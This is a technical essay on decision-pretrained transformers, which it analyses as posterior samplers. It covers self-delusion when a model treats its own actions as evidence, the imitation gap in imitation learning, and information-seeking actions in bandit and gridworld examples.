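Suppose the model starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end, ten steps away. The model's first output is 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right. If it samples left, its next input includes that move, which the expert for the right-hand goal would never have made. The posterior on the left-hand goal therefore rises to 1, and the model moves left for the remaining nine steps.

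The model keeps walking left because its own random move appears in its input as the expert's. It has learned nothing about the goal in this time. If the left end is empty, the episode is added to the context as ordinary evidence, and the model walks right in the next episode.

The DPT model that Lee and colleagues tested in MDPs does not receive the list of moves from the current episode. In the corridor, such a model would output 0.5 for each direction at every step, even one step from the left end, because the query states in training carry no information about where the goal is. It would therefore walk at random, with a 1 in 512 chance of reaching an end within ten steps. A random walk's squared distance from its starting point grows by 1 per step on average and is 100 at either end, so the model would need 100 steps on average, while the committed one needs 10.

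Lee and colleagues describe the simpler model as a convenient approximation in MDPs and leave the gap between it and true posterior sampling as an open problem. In Dark Room, the form of this gap follows from how they compute the labels. The expert moves up or down to the goal's row, then sideways. When the context is empty and the player is in the second row from the bottom, about 80% of the possible goals are above the player and 10% are below, so the model mostly moves up. In the second row from the top, it mostly moves down. In its first episode, the model should therefore hover around the middle rows, which no single expert would do.

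Despite this, the simpler model found new goals in Dark Room faster on average than algorithm distillation did. Commitment may help less there than in the corridor. A committed sampler walks from its starting corner to one square, nine steps away on average, and stays there for the rest of the 100 steps, as the expert does at the goal. It therefore checks only about ten squares per episode. A sampler that keeps switching targets keeps moving and can check more. Lee and colleagues did not compare the two versions, so this explanation is a conjecture.

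### Why sampling produces exploration

A DPT model explores because the user samples from a posterior that is still wide, and it stops as the posterior narrows. Suppose again that one arm always pays 0.5 and the other has a fixed but unknown payout, which is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 otherwise. An ideal DPT model gives the safe arm a probability of 0.9. A user who always takes the most probable action instead of sampling pulls the safe arm every time, so she never learns about the other arm. Over 500 pulls, her expected regret is 0.1 × 0.4 × 500 = 20.

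A user who samples from the same output pulls the safe arm nine times on average before trying the unknown arm. If the unknown arm is worse, she loses 0.4 once. If it is better, she has lost 0.4 on each earlier pull, or 3.6 on average. Her expected regret is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.72. A return-maximising agent with 500 pulls ahead tries the unknown arm at once and has an expected regret of 0.36. Sampling therefore has twice the expected regret of the best possible policy here, but always taking the most probable action has almost 28 times the expected regret of sampling.

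Even offline, where exploration has no value, the most probable action does not always maximise expected reward. If one arm always pays 0.5 and another pays 0.6 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, the model picks the second arm because it is more likely to be the best, even though its expected payout is only 0.36. The labels record which arm is best but not by how much, so the model's output cannot reflect the size of a possible loss.

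The type of loss also matters. Suppose the best price is equally likely to be 10 or 20. A network trained on squared error will output the average, 15, which isn't the best price in either case. Because it outputs a single number, there is no distribution to sample from. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies pricing and inventory problems alongside bandits. It describes the pretrained transformer as a near Bayes-optimal predictor of the best action and explains why it may lack exploration. This can be an advantage over short horizons. In runs of up to about 50 steps, the paper's model behaved more greedily than UCB and Thompson sampling and had much lower regret, because those algorithms are designed for long runs.

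### The bandit experiments

When Lee and colleagues sampled actions from their five-arm bandit model, the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling on average over 200 new bandits. UCB (upper confidence bound) pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus. The bonus here is $\sqrt{1/n_a}$ for an arm with $n_a$ pulls, so UCB favours arms it has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues tried several bonus sizes and kept the best.

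They also gave the model fixed contexts and took its most probable action. Under this test, the model matched Thompson sampling and clearly beat two simpler rules. One picks the arm with the highest average so far, which a few lucky pulls can distort. The other subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, so it avoids arms with little data.

These results show that the model is good at bandits, but they are weak evidence that it samples from a posterior. UCB reaches about the same regret without sampling. The Thompson sampling in this comparison was also inexact, because it assumed that average payouts were normally distributed when they were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

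An experiment by Lin and colleagues separates the two algorithms better. They trained a transformer to predict the best arm in five-armed bandits where each pull either wins or loses, with 200 pulls per run. Thompson sampling has higher regret than UCB in these bandits, and over 500 simulated runs the transformer's regret followed that of Thompson sampling. The derivation predicts this weakness, which would not be expected in a network that had become as good as possible at earning reward.

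Lee and colleagues also tested linear bandits. Each of the ten arms has two fixed numbers as its features, and each task has two hidden weights, one per feature. An arm's average payout is the sum of each feature times its weight, so a good result from one arm is a good sign for arms with similar features. A player who knows the features has to estimate only two weights, not ten average payouts.

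Each training context contained 200 pulls chosen by a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. The transformer was not given the arms' features, but it could learn from a million training examples that certain arms tend to be good in the same tasks. On 200 new tasks, it had much lower regret than this version of Thompson sampling and nearly matched LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features.

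This result is consistent with the derivation. The model approximates posterior sampling with the true distribution of tasks as its prior, while the algorithm that collected the contexts used a wrong prior, in which the arms are independent. The model gets the better prior from the labels, which pair the evidence in each context with the best arm for that task.

### Regret bounds and what the model can surpass

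Because Theorem 1 makes the ideal model's behaviour identical to posterior sampling, any regret bound for posterior sampling carries over to it. Lee and colleagues transfer two existing bounds in this way. For MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\mathcal{C}\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\right),$$

where $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out constants and logarithms, and $\mathcal{C}$ limits how much more common any task may be in deployment than in training. For linear bandits with $d$ features and $K$ pulls, and with the same distribution of tasks in training and deployment, the bound is

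$$\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(d\sqrt{K}\right).$$

Thompson sampling that ignores the features has a bound of $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K})$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms.

Both bounds grow with the square root of $K$, so quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the bound, and the average regret per episode tends to zero. The bounds apply to regret averaged over tasks, so regret on a single task can still be high. The MDP bound also applies only to the version of the model that receives the moves of the current episode.

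The bounds explain less about the experiments than one might expect. With two features and ten arms, $d$ is 2 and $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}$ is about 3.2, a small difference next to the constants that the notation hides. With two features and 10,000 arms, the figures would be 2 and 100. For Dark Room, which has 100 states, five actions and 100 steps, the MDP bound is about 224,000 × $\sqrt{K}$ with the hidden factors and $\mathcal{C}$ set to 1. A player who never finds the goal loses at most 100 per episode, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about five million episodes. The bound must cover every distribution over MDPs of that size, whereas Dark Room has only 100 possible tasks. Lee and colleagues note that such extra structure could tighten the bound.

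On linear bandits, DPT does better than the data in its training contexts, and Lee and colleagues present this as evidence that it can improve on its training data. But each training example also contains a label from an expert that always pulls the best arm and so has no regret. DPT does worse than this expert because it has to find out which arm is best.

The player who collected the contexts provided only evidence. The network was trained to predict the optimal actions, not to copy hers, so the result is less surprising than it looks when the two sources are confused. Similarly, a doctor can make a good diagnosis from an incompetent colleague's notes if they record the symptoms, particularly if the doctor trained on cases where she later learned the correct answer.

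### Averaging over what the model cannot see

Lin and colleagues show that the derivation is a special case of a more general one. In their framework, one algorithm collects a trajectory $D_T$ of $T$ steps in an environment $\mathsf{M}$, and an expert labels each step. The expert may use any part of the trajectory, including later steps, and may know the environment. The network sees only the history $D_{t-1}$ and the current state $s_t$. Lin and colleagues prove that supervised pretraining recovers

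$$\overline{\mathsf{Alg}}_E(a \mid D_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathsf{Alg}^t_E(a \mid D_T, \mathsf{M}) \;\middle|\; D_{t-1}, s_t\right],$$

which is the expert's action probability averaged over everything that the network cannot see.

In algorithm distillation there is nothing to average over, so the network learns the expert algorithm itself. In decision pretraining the network averages the optimal policies over the possible environments, which results in Thompson sampling. The model's behaviour is random because of the knowledge hidden from it, even if those policies are deterministic.

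An expert who estimates the best arm from the complete trajectory lies between these cases. At pull 10 of 200, the network can predict only how likely each arm is to look best at the end. Those probabilities depend on who makes the other 190 pulls, since a player who neglects arm 4 may never discover that it is the best. Lin and colleagues prove that the network still behaves much like Thompson sampling if the expert's probability of naming each arm is close to the probability, given the complete trajectory, that the arm is the best.

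They also trained the same kind of transformer on win-or-lose bandits with UCB's own choices as labels, and its regret matched UCB's. UCB beats Thompson sampling in these bandits, so the network trained on an expert that had to search for the best arm got more reward than the one trained on an expert that already knew it. Averaging over informed experts therefore produces a good search strategy, but not the best one.

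Lin and colleagues bound the difference in total reward between a network trained on limited data and the averaged expert. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training trajectories, but it also contains a factor of $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ measures how much the averaged expert's play differs from the play in the training contexts. In algorithm distillation, the play is the same in both, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 1. Otherwise, $\mathcal{R}$ can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if the player in the contexts pulls one of five arms at random each time and the averaged expert never randomizes, $\mathcal{R}$ is $5^T$ after $T$ pulls, or nearly ten million after ten pulls.

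In practice the effect is milder. Lin and colleagues varied the share of training contexts that came from Thompson sampling, and the rest came from random play. The transformer's regret rose with the share of random play. But even when all the contexts came from random play, it imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 pulls, longer than the bound would suggest. Later in a run, Thompson sampling pulls one arm nearly every time, and random play almost never produces such a lopsided history. Lee and colleagues' model may have avoided this problem because they tilted many of its training contexts towards a single arm.

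To address the mismatch, Wang and colleagues let the current version of the transformer generate two thirds of the new training histories after an early phase of training. They still label these histories with the optimal actions. The transformer chooses its actions from the visible history alone, so these contexts are compliant. Lee and colleagues prove that all compliant sources that cover the same contexts lead to the same ideal predictor. Training on the new histories should therefore bring the transformer closer to posterior sampling on histories it generates itself, without changing the ideal predictor.

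Within this framework, a pretrained network can at best match the averaged expert. Lin and colleagues suggest it might do better if it continued to train on the rewards from its own interactions, as in RL².

### How each view reads the theorem

Theorem 1 nearly restates the simulator view. The version that receives its own moves even keeps the same expert for a whole episode, much as a language model keeps a character consistent because the earlier lines of the story are in its input. If a prediction of this kind fails in a trained model, one of the theorem's assumptions must not hold, most likely the exact fit.

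An advocate of the agent view can reply that posterior sampling is itself a method for earning reward. The theorem also concerns only the probabilities of actions. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) restates it as the transformer implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, sampling a task and following that task's optimal policy. But a network could behave identically by estimating each arm's payout and its own uncertainty and converting these into action probabilities, without representing any expert. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* deliberately leaves the mechanism open and defines a posterior sampler only by its action probabilities.

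The theorem counts against the claim that an ideal DPT model is a return-maximising agent. The formula does not depend on the number of remaining pulls, which is why the model had twice the necessary regret in the example with the unknown arm. The theorem is still compatible with a weaker agent view, in which the model pursues reward by a good but suboptimal method, as many human decision makers would.

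## Whether the model treats its own actions as evidence

Theorem 1 assumes that the players whose actions appear in the training contexts did not know the task. This matters because an informed player's actions are evidence about the task. A student who watches a grandmaster sacrifice a queen can infer that the sacrifice probably works, even if she cannot see why. If she then sacrifices her own queen on a guess, her move is not evidence that the sacrifice works. A network that has learned to predict experts can wrongly treat its own moves as evidence, because they enter its input in the same form as the experts' moves did in training. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error *self-delusion*.

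### The prize and the frog

In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand. Before she acts, the model correctly gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once she has opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

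Now the model chooses a box itself by sampling from its own prediction. Suppose it samples box 1. In every recording where somebody opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. But this time the choice was in effect a coin toss, so the box will contain a frog half the time.

To *condition* on an action is to treat it as the choice of someone who may have known the task. To *intervene* on it, written $\text{do}(a)$, is to treat it as set from outside, without such knowledge. If $\tau$ is the task, $a$ the action and $o$ its outcome, the two posteriors that Ortega and colleagues compare are, up to the scaling that makes each sum to 1 over all tasks,

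$$p(\tau \mid a, o) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\; \pi_\tau(a)\; p_\tau(o \mid a)$$

and

$$p(\tau \mid \text{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\; p_\tau(o \mid a).$$

Here $\pi_\tau(a)$ is the probability that the expert would take this action in task $\tau$, and $p_\tau(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the action would have this outcome. Both formulas use the outcome, but the second omits $\pi_\tau(a)$. Before the player looks into the box, there is no outcome, so conditioning puts all the probability on the chosen box, while intervening leaves that box's probability at 0.5.

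Intervening correctly requires knowing what causes what. If a host waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it, choosing box 1 would determine where the prize is. Conventional reinforcement learning algorithms need no special step to use the second formula, because they assign no probabilities to their own actions.

### An unrewarded pull

Ortega and colleagues also built a five-armed bandit. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. At first, each arm has a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward.

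| | Weight if arm 3 is best | Weight for each other arm | New probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33 |
| Intervening | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.077 |

Under conditioning, the failure makes arm 3 look better, so the probability that the model pulls it again rises from 0.20 to 0.27. Under intervention, that probability falls to 0.14.

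This happens because the expert's choice is stronger evidence than the reward. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when another arm is, but a failure on arm 3 is only three times as likely when it is not the best arm as when it is. A pull of arm 3 followed by a failure therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than any particular other arm. After five failures in a row on arm 3, the probability that it is the best arm is 0.89 under conditioning and about 0.001 under intervention.

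Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each rule, where arm 1 is best. Under conditioning, one run pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, collected five rewards and never tried arm 1. Another pulled arm 2 fourteen times and arm 1 once. The third happened to try arm 1 on its second pull and soon settled on it. Under intervention, all three runs tried several arms first, and 14 of the 15 pulls in their last five rounds were of arm 1.

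Six short runs can only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic suggests that longer runs would seldom correct the model's mistake. Once the model is nearly certain that a wrong arm is best, it pulls that arm 60% of the time. A failure on that arm doubles the odds in its favour, and a success multiplies them by 18. Pulls of the true best arm lower those odds, but they make up only 10% of the total.

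### How compliant contexts prevent the error

DPT's input also contains actions, and the network's own actions join them in online deployment. Let $\beta_\tau$ be the rule by which the player in the training contexts chose her actions in task $\tau$. The posterior that the network learns is then

$$p(\tau \mid D) \propto p(\tau) \prod_j \beta_\tau(a_j \mid s_j, D_{j-1})\, R_\tau(r_j \mid s_j, a_j)\, T_\tau(s'_j \mid s_j, a_j).$$

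In a compliant context, $\beta_\tau$ is the same for every task, so it cancels, leaving the interventional posterior. For example, if a player pulls the five arms at random, the factor is 0.2 whichever arm is best. An ideal DPT model trained on such contexts gives arm 3 a probability of 0.077 after one unrewarded pull of that arm, regardless of who made the pull.

Compliant players may still strongly favour some actions. In many of Lee and colleagues' bandit contexts, one arm gets most of the pulls, but the researchers pick that arm without regard to its payout. The network can therefore learn that an arm's popularity is not evidence of its payout. For another model, they favoured the best arm instead, which made popularity evidence of a high payout. A network trained that way would be right to use this evidence when an expert had filled the context, but not when it had filled the context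 itself.

Compliance also depends on how much of the history the network sees. Lee and colleagues name PPO as a compliant source, which is true of a complete PPO run because each action depends only on earlier experience in the task. But their Dark Room contexts contain only 100 steps from runs of 100,000. Late in a run, the player walks straight to the goal because of experience that the context omits, so these contexts seem to break the definition. The model trained on them still did about as well as the standard one. This is probably because Dark Room's rewards have no noise, though that is an inference. One unrewarded visit to a square rules it out as the goal, whatever the actions suggest. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that self-delusion matters little when observations reveal the task.

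### Asking the expert or watching her

Ortega and colleagues' own remedy is *counterfactual teaching*. The researchers draw a task and reveal it to the expert but not to the network. At each step the network predicts the expert's action and samples its own action from that prediction. The sampled action goes into the network's memory, and the environment responds to it. The expert then reveals what she would have done, and her answer affects only the loss. The method is called counterfactual because the loss penalizes the network for giving low probability to the action the expert would have taken, not for the action the network took.

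The proof that this works relies on the same cancellation. The network chose every action in the history without access to the task, so those choices have the same probability in every task, and that probability cancels. The network's best prediction is therefore $P(a_t \mid \text{do}(a_{<t}), o_{<t})$, the probability of the expert's next action given the earlier observations, with the network's own earlier actions treated as interventions.

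Decision pretraining likewise keeps the expert's answer out of the history, but any uninformed player can generate that history. This takes less work, because no expert has to supply answers while the network plays, but the network may later produce histories that were rare in training. Ortega and colleagues avoid this mismatch by having the network generate its own histories during training. Wang and colleagues use counterfactual teaching, though they don't call it that. The partly trained transformer plays, and the researchers supply the optimal actions.

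An older method, DAgger, also has an expert label the situations a student reaches. It is meant to prepare the student for situations missing from the demonstrations, and it helps less when the student already predicts the expert well. Better prediction does not remove self-delusion, which occurs in the box example even though the model predicts the recordings as well as anyone could without knowing the task.

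A library of recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert's answers. If the expert in a recording opens box 1 but the network samples box 2, the recording doesn't show what would happen after opening box 2. The researchers could switch to a recording that begins with box 2, but that recording comes from a different task, in which the prize was in box 2. More recordings don't help, because no informed expert ever opens the box with the frog. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and solving it would require assumptions about what the experts knew.

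With such assumptions, recordings are sometimes enough. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows how to use a causal diagram to determine whether an imitator can match a demonstrator who sees more than it does. In one example, a driver reacts to car horns, but the recordings contain no sound. An imitator that sees the cars in front, behind and to the side can work out when the horns sound and matches the driver's reward of 1. Without the side view, no policy earns more than 0.5 on average.

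Removing past actions from the input does not always solve the problem either, because other inputs can still reveal them. The standard example of *causal confusion*, a known problem in imitation learning, is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) connects this to Ortega and colleagues' analysis by treating the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the imitator brakes unnecessarily, the light comes on, and the imitator then treats the light as a reason to keep braking.

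### Commitment within one episode

The version of DPT in Theorem 1 conditions on its own actions, but only until the episode ends. It weights each task by the probability that the task's expert would have made the model's moves so far. Treating those moves as interventions would leave this factor out. Including it is self-delusion by Ortega and colleagues' definition, and it keeps the model in the corridor walking left. Lee and colleagues do not describe it this way, and the explanation that follows is an inference from the two sets of formulas.

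The model samples its first move from the correct posterior, and the list of its moves then records which task it is acting on. Its unfounded certainty about the task affects only its choice of actions, and committing to one guess for a while is useful when the goal is many steps away. However, the model cannot react to what it finds until the next episode, and posterior sampling has the same limitation.

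The model starts a new list in the next episode, and then only the results of the old moves count as evidence. Suppose the left end of the corridor was empty and the list carried over. The rewards would rule out the left-hand goal, the old moves would rule out the right-hand one, and no task would fit the input.

### Language models that read their own words

A language model's replies become part of its input for the rest of a conversation. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when she repeats her question. They suggest that such dialogues arise when a model treats its own sentences as evidence about the menu.

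*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have often looked the name up, so when the guess appears in the model's input, the model assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author and builds on the guess in later sentences.

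In dialogue, the correction is to treat the user's words as evidence and the model's as interventions. This is hard to learn because either party might write almost any sentence, and what a word implies depends on who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word and its intervened version as two different symbols during training. A two-word vocabulary then has 64 possible three-word histories instead of 8. Chat systems mark who wrote each turn, so the input contains the necessary information, but a network will learn to use it only if its training data includes assistant turns that were guesses, followed by what was true.

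### Training on the model's own outputs

Douglas and colleagues tested this kind of training on a small transformer that had to open a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were always the same and the last five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and opened the lock without a wrong move. The transformer could learn the first ten positions but could only guess the last five. In its training data, every final flip had opened the lock.

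Delusion was measured by how far the network's predicted probability that the lock would open was from the true probability. Further training on the network's own attempts, with the unsuccessful ones marked as failures, reduced this measure from 1.39 to 0.18. The network had stopped predicting success after a wrong guess, but it was hardly better at finding the code, with its success rate rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

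Marking the failures is essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output ends up in its training text, learning from it will only confirm the model's delusions. In the padlock experiment, the network's actions came with the lock's true response. Without a similar check on the text, a false claim about Maxwell would look like another source that names him.

More recent experiments have found that large language models can become less accurate when their earlier answers contain errors, although these experiments do not isolate self-delusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They counted an addition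 as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Still, the more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The errors affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

The dictionary gives the model everything it needs, so no hidden fact about the task explains this result. But the history is evidence about whoever is writing it. A good predictor that reads a series of wrong sums should expect another, because careless people tend to stay careless. Sinha and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that training rewards predicting the likely continuation of a text. On this account, the model treats its own errors as evidence about which character it is simulating.

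The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the same family of models kept count reliably when each turn only required adding 1.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated the wrong answers, and performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Gemini could reason briefly before answering, so a little reasoning does not seem to reliably prevent the problem.

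Self-delusion concerns only the model's own words, but wrong suggestions from the user had similar effects, so some of the damage must come from a general tendency to follow whatever the context contains. A cleaner test would compare the effect of the same guess about a hidden fact when it appears in the user's turn and when it appears in the model's. A model that correctly treats its own actions as interventions should treat the user's guess as evidence, but not its own.

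One remedy is to delete the model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations with four models, up to GPT-5.2. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, the next reply was often as good as with the full history. In one conversation, a user asked for code to analyse data with one method, then later with another. The model carried over a setting from its old code that was wrong for the new method and caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when the old code was removed. Deletion goes further than intervention because it removes what the model said along with the false evidence. It did little harm here partly because 36% of the users' later messages did not depend on earlier turns.

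### Better data or a better goal

A pure simulator of informed experts acts badly wherever the experts know something it cannot observe. It continues as if an expert had chosen its past actions for good reasons, even though it chose them without those reasons. Compliant contexts and counterfactual teaching both remove this error by changing which histories the network learns from. The network is still trained only to predict, so removing the error doesn't require giving the model a goal of its own.

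Nam and colleagues provide some evidence that a goal is not enough without the right histories. They trained three small language models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. After the standard form of this training, the models still repeated mistakes in the conversation. When the researchers added conversations with artificial mistakes to the training, the models performed 43 to 60% better after such mistakes than they did with the standard form. Both versions rewarded correct answers, so the reward alone does not explain the improvement.

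Training on reward often also produces suitable histories. An RL² network acts in its environment during training, so its history contains its own uninformed actions and their real results, and it would earn less reward if it treated those actions as an expert's. It is therefore easy to attribute an improvement to the reward objective when it depends on the data.

For standard DPT, how the model treats its own actions cannot distinguish the two views, because an ideal simulator trained on compliant contexts and a return-maximising agent both learn only from the results of their actions. The two views predict different behaviour if researchers train the network on contexts from players who knew the task and then let it act online. A simulator should then tend to repeat its early choices, as in the runs that got stuck on arms 2 and 3, whereas a return-maximising agent would abandon an arm that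 kept failing.

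## Exploratory actions that no informed expert would take

Some actions are useful only to a player who does not know the task. An expert who knows it never takes them, so they never appear as labels in decision pretraining. The ideal DPT model averages the experts' action probabilities, so an action that no expert takes gets probability zero, whatever the context contains. A return-maximising agent would take the action whenever it expected the information gained to increase its total return. The two views differ more sharply here than on the earlier bandits, where the agent and the predictor tried the same arms at different times.

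### A safe option that is never the best

Suppose there are two equally likely tasks and three actions.

| Action | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 | Average reward | Probability under the ideal DPT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expert takes A in the first task and C in the second. A model that has learned to predict her therefore never takes B and earns 0.5 on average, whereas a return-maximising agent with a single choice always takes B and earns 0.9. More training would not help, because any probability the model moved to B would increase its loss.

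In this example, the ideal DPT model and the return-maximising agent act differently only in short runs, or when the player cannot see her rewards. A player who tries A learns from the reward which task she is in, so over $n$ rounds she earns $n - 0.5$ on average, compared with $0.9n$ for taking B every time. The totals are equal at five rounds. In longer runs, the agent also starts with A or C, and the model plays optimally.

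### An action that only provides information

The difference persists in longer runs when the neglected action provides information that the player would otherwise have to collect slowly. Suppose exactly one of 100 arms gives a reward of 1 per pull and the others give nothing. Another action gives no reward but reveals the rewarding arm. A return-maximising agent takes this action first and loses one round. Posterior sampling never takes it, because it is not the best action in any task. It tries the arms in random order and makes 49.5 unrewarded pulls on average before it finds the right one. With one round left, the return-maximising agent would also guess an arm, but with two rounds left, its expected total reward is 1 if it takes the revealing action and 0.03 if it guesses.

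This example adapts one from the tutorial by Russo and colleagues. In their version, the revealing action gives a small reward whose size depends on which arm is the good one. They use it to show that Thompson sampling works well when the best way to learn about an action is to try it, and can be far from optimal otherwise.

An ideal DPT model would even know how to use the result of the revealing action. If the players in its training contexts acted at random, some of them took that action, and the label was then always the arm it revealed. The model would therefore pick the right arm at once when given such a context offline. But it would never take the revealing action itself online, because the loss does not train it to take actions for the information they provide.

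One established algorithm does make that connection. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose actions so as to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret in this round})^2}{\text{information gained about which action is best}}.$$

In the example with 100 arms, pulling an arm has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields about 0.08 bits, a ratio of 12. The revealing action has a regret of 1 and yields 6.6 bits, a ratio of 0.15, so the algorithm takes it. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) proves the same for a later variant. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the advantage over Thompson sampling can be dramatic where it helps to seek information deliberately. But the ratio does not depend on the number of rounds left, so the algorithm would take the revealing action even in the last round, when the information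 is useless. An algorithm can therefore seek information without being a return-maximising agent.

### The imitation gap

Researchers in imitation learning met this problem before decision pretraining existed. They call the loss that arises when an expert knows something its imitator cannot see the *imitation gap*. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate it with $N$ doors. The first door has a combination lock with a fixed code and always pays 1. One of the other doors, chosen at random in each episode, pays 2, and the rest are poisoned and pay −2. The expert knows which door is which and opens the one that pays 2. Her imitator can only pick at random among the $N - 1$ doors without a lock, so its expected return is

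$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

With four doors this is −0.67, and it approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. A player who knows the code but not which doors are poisoned does best by opening the first door, which guarantees 1.

The locked door corresponds to action B, and this example also depends on allowing only one choice per episode. If a player could choose repeatedly among the same four doors, searching for the one that pays 2 would beat choosing the locked door in any run of more than four rounds.

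Weihs and colleagues trained networks on the version with four doors and a ten-digit code, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Imitation scored −0.59, close to the prediction. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the score for entering a wrong code. The lock has 59,049 possible codes, so a network that learns only from reward will hardly ever open it. Combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17.

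Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It trains a second set of outputs purely to imitate the expert and uses them to find out where imitation is possible. At each step, the imitation loss gets the weight

$$w = e^{-\alpha d},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the expert's action probabilities and those of the pure imitator, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Reinforcement learning gets the remaining weight, $1 - w$. When the network chooses a door, the expert is certain and the imitator gives each of three doors a probability of one third. The distance is then 1.1, and with $\alpha = 4$ imitation has a weight of only 0.01. The code, by contrast, is the same in every episode, so an imitator can learn it. This presumably explains the perfect score: the network learned the code from the expert and the choice of door from reward.

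Another of their experiments includes an action similar to the revealing action. A player has to cross a 25 × 25 grid in the dark, and one extra action switches on the light for the rest of the episode. The expert knows the map, so she always walks the shortest path and never switches on the light. The table gives the average reward, with a maximum of 1, for grids where the obstacles are lava, which ends the episode, and for grids where they are harmless walls.

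| Training | Lava, light on | Lava, dark with switch | Walls, light on | Walls, dark with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.88 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| ADVISOR | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Imitation's fall from 0.88 to 0 matches the averaging argument's prediction. But reinforcement learning did no better in the dark, and it also failed with the light on, because its networks hardly ever reached the goal by chance and so had no reward to learn from. A network's failure to use the switch is therefore poor evidence that it is a predictor, since a network trained for reward may also fail to use it.

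### What demonstrations leave out

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, ask what an imitator would need if it received no rewards. In their main example, one of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The player can listen before opening a door, for a reward of −1. If listening always identifies the right door, a player who listens gets $10\gamma - 1$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The expert never listens because it already knows where the tiger is. An imitator copies this, so it opens a door at random and gets $-45\gamma$ on average. With no discounting, the two returns are 9 and −45.

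Demonstrations cannot fix this on their own. The experts never listened, so their behaviour would look the same whether the penalty for listening was almost zero or as large as the penalty for meeting the tiger. Vuorio and colleagues therefore infer the experts' goals from the demonstrations, taking into account that the experts knew the hidden fact, and add a prior on the penalty for exploring, which the researchers have to supply. A reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for a player who has these goals but lacks the experts' knowledge.

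The prior determines how the player behaves. If it gives listening almost as much weight as finding the gold, the player listens for longer and finds the gold more often. If it weights the two equally, the player listens forever, and if it heavily penalizes listening, the player guesses like an imitator. In a larger maze with image inputs, a range of intermediate weights worked about as well as a hand-written reward. The researchers also had to specify in advance which states count as exploration. The experiments used the exact posterior over the hidden fact, which would be unavailable in most real problems.

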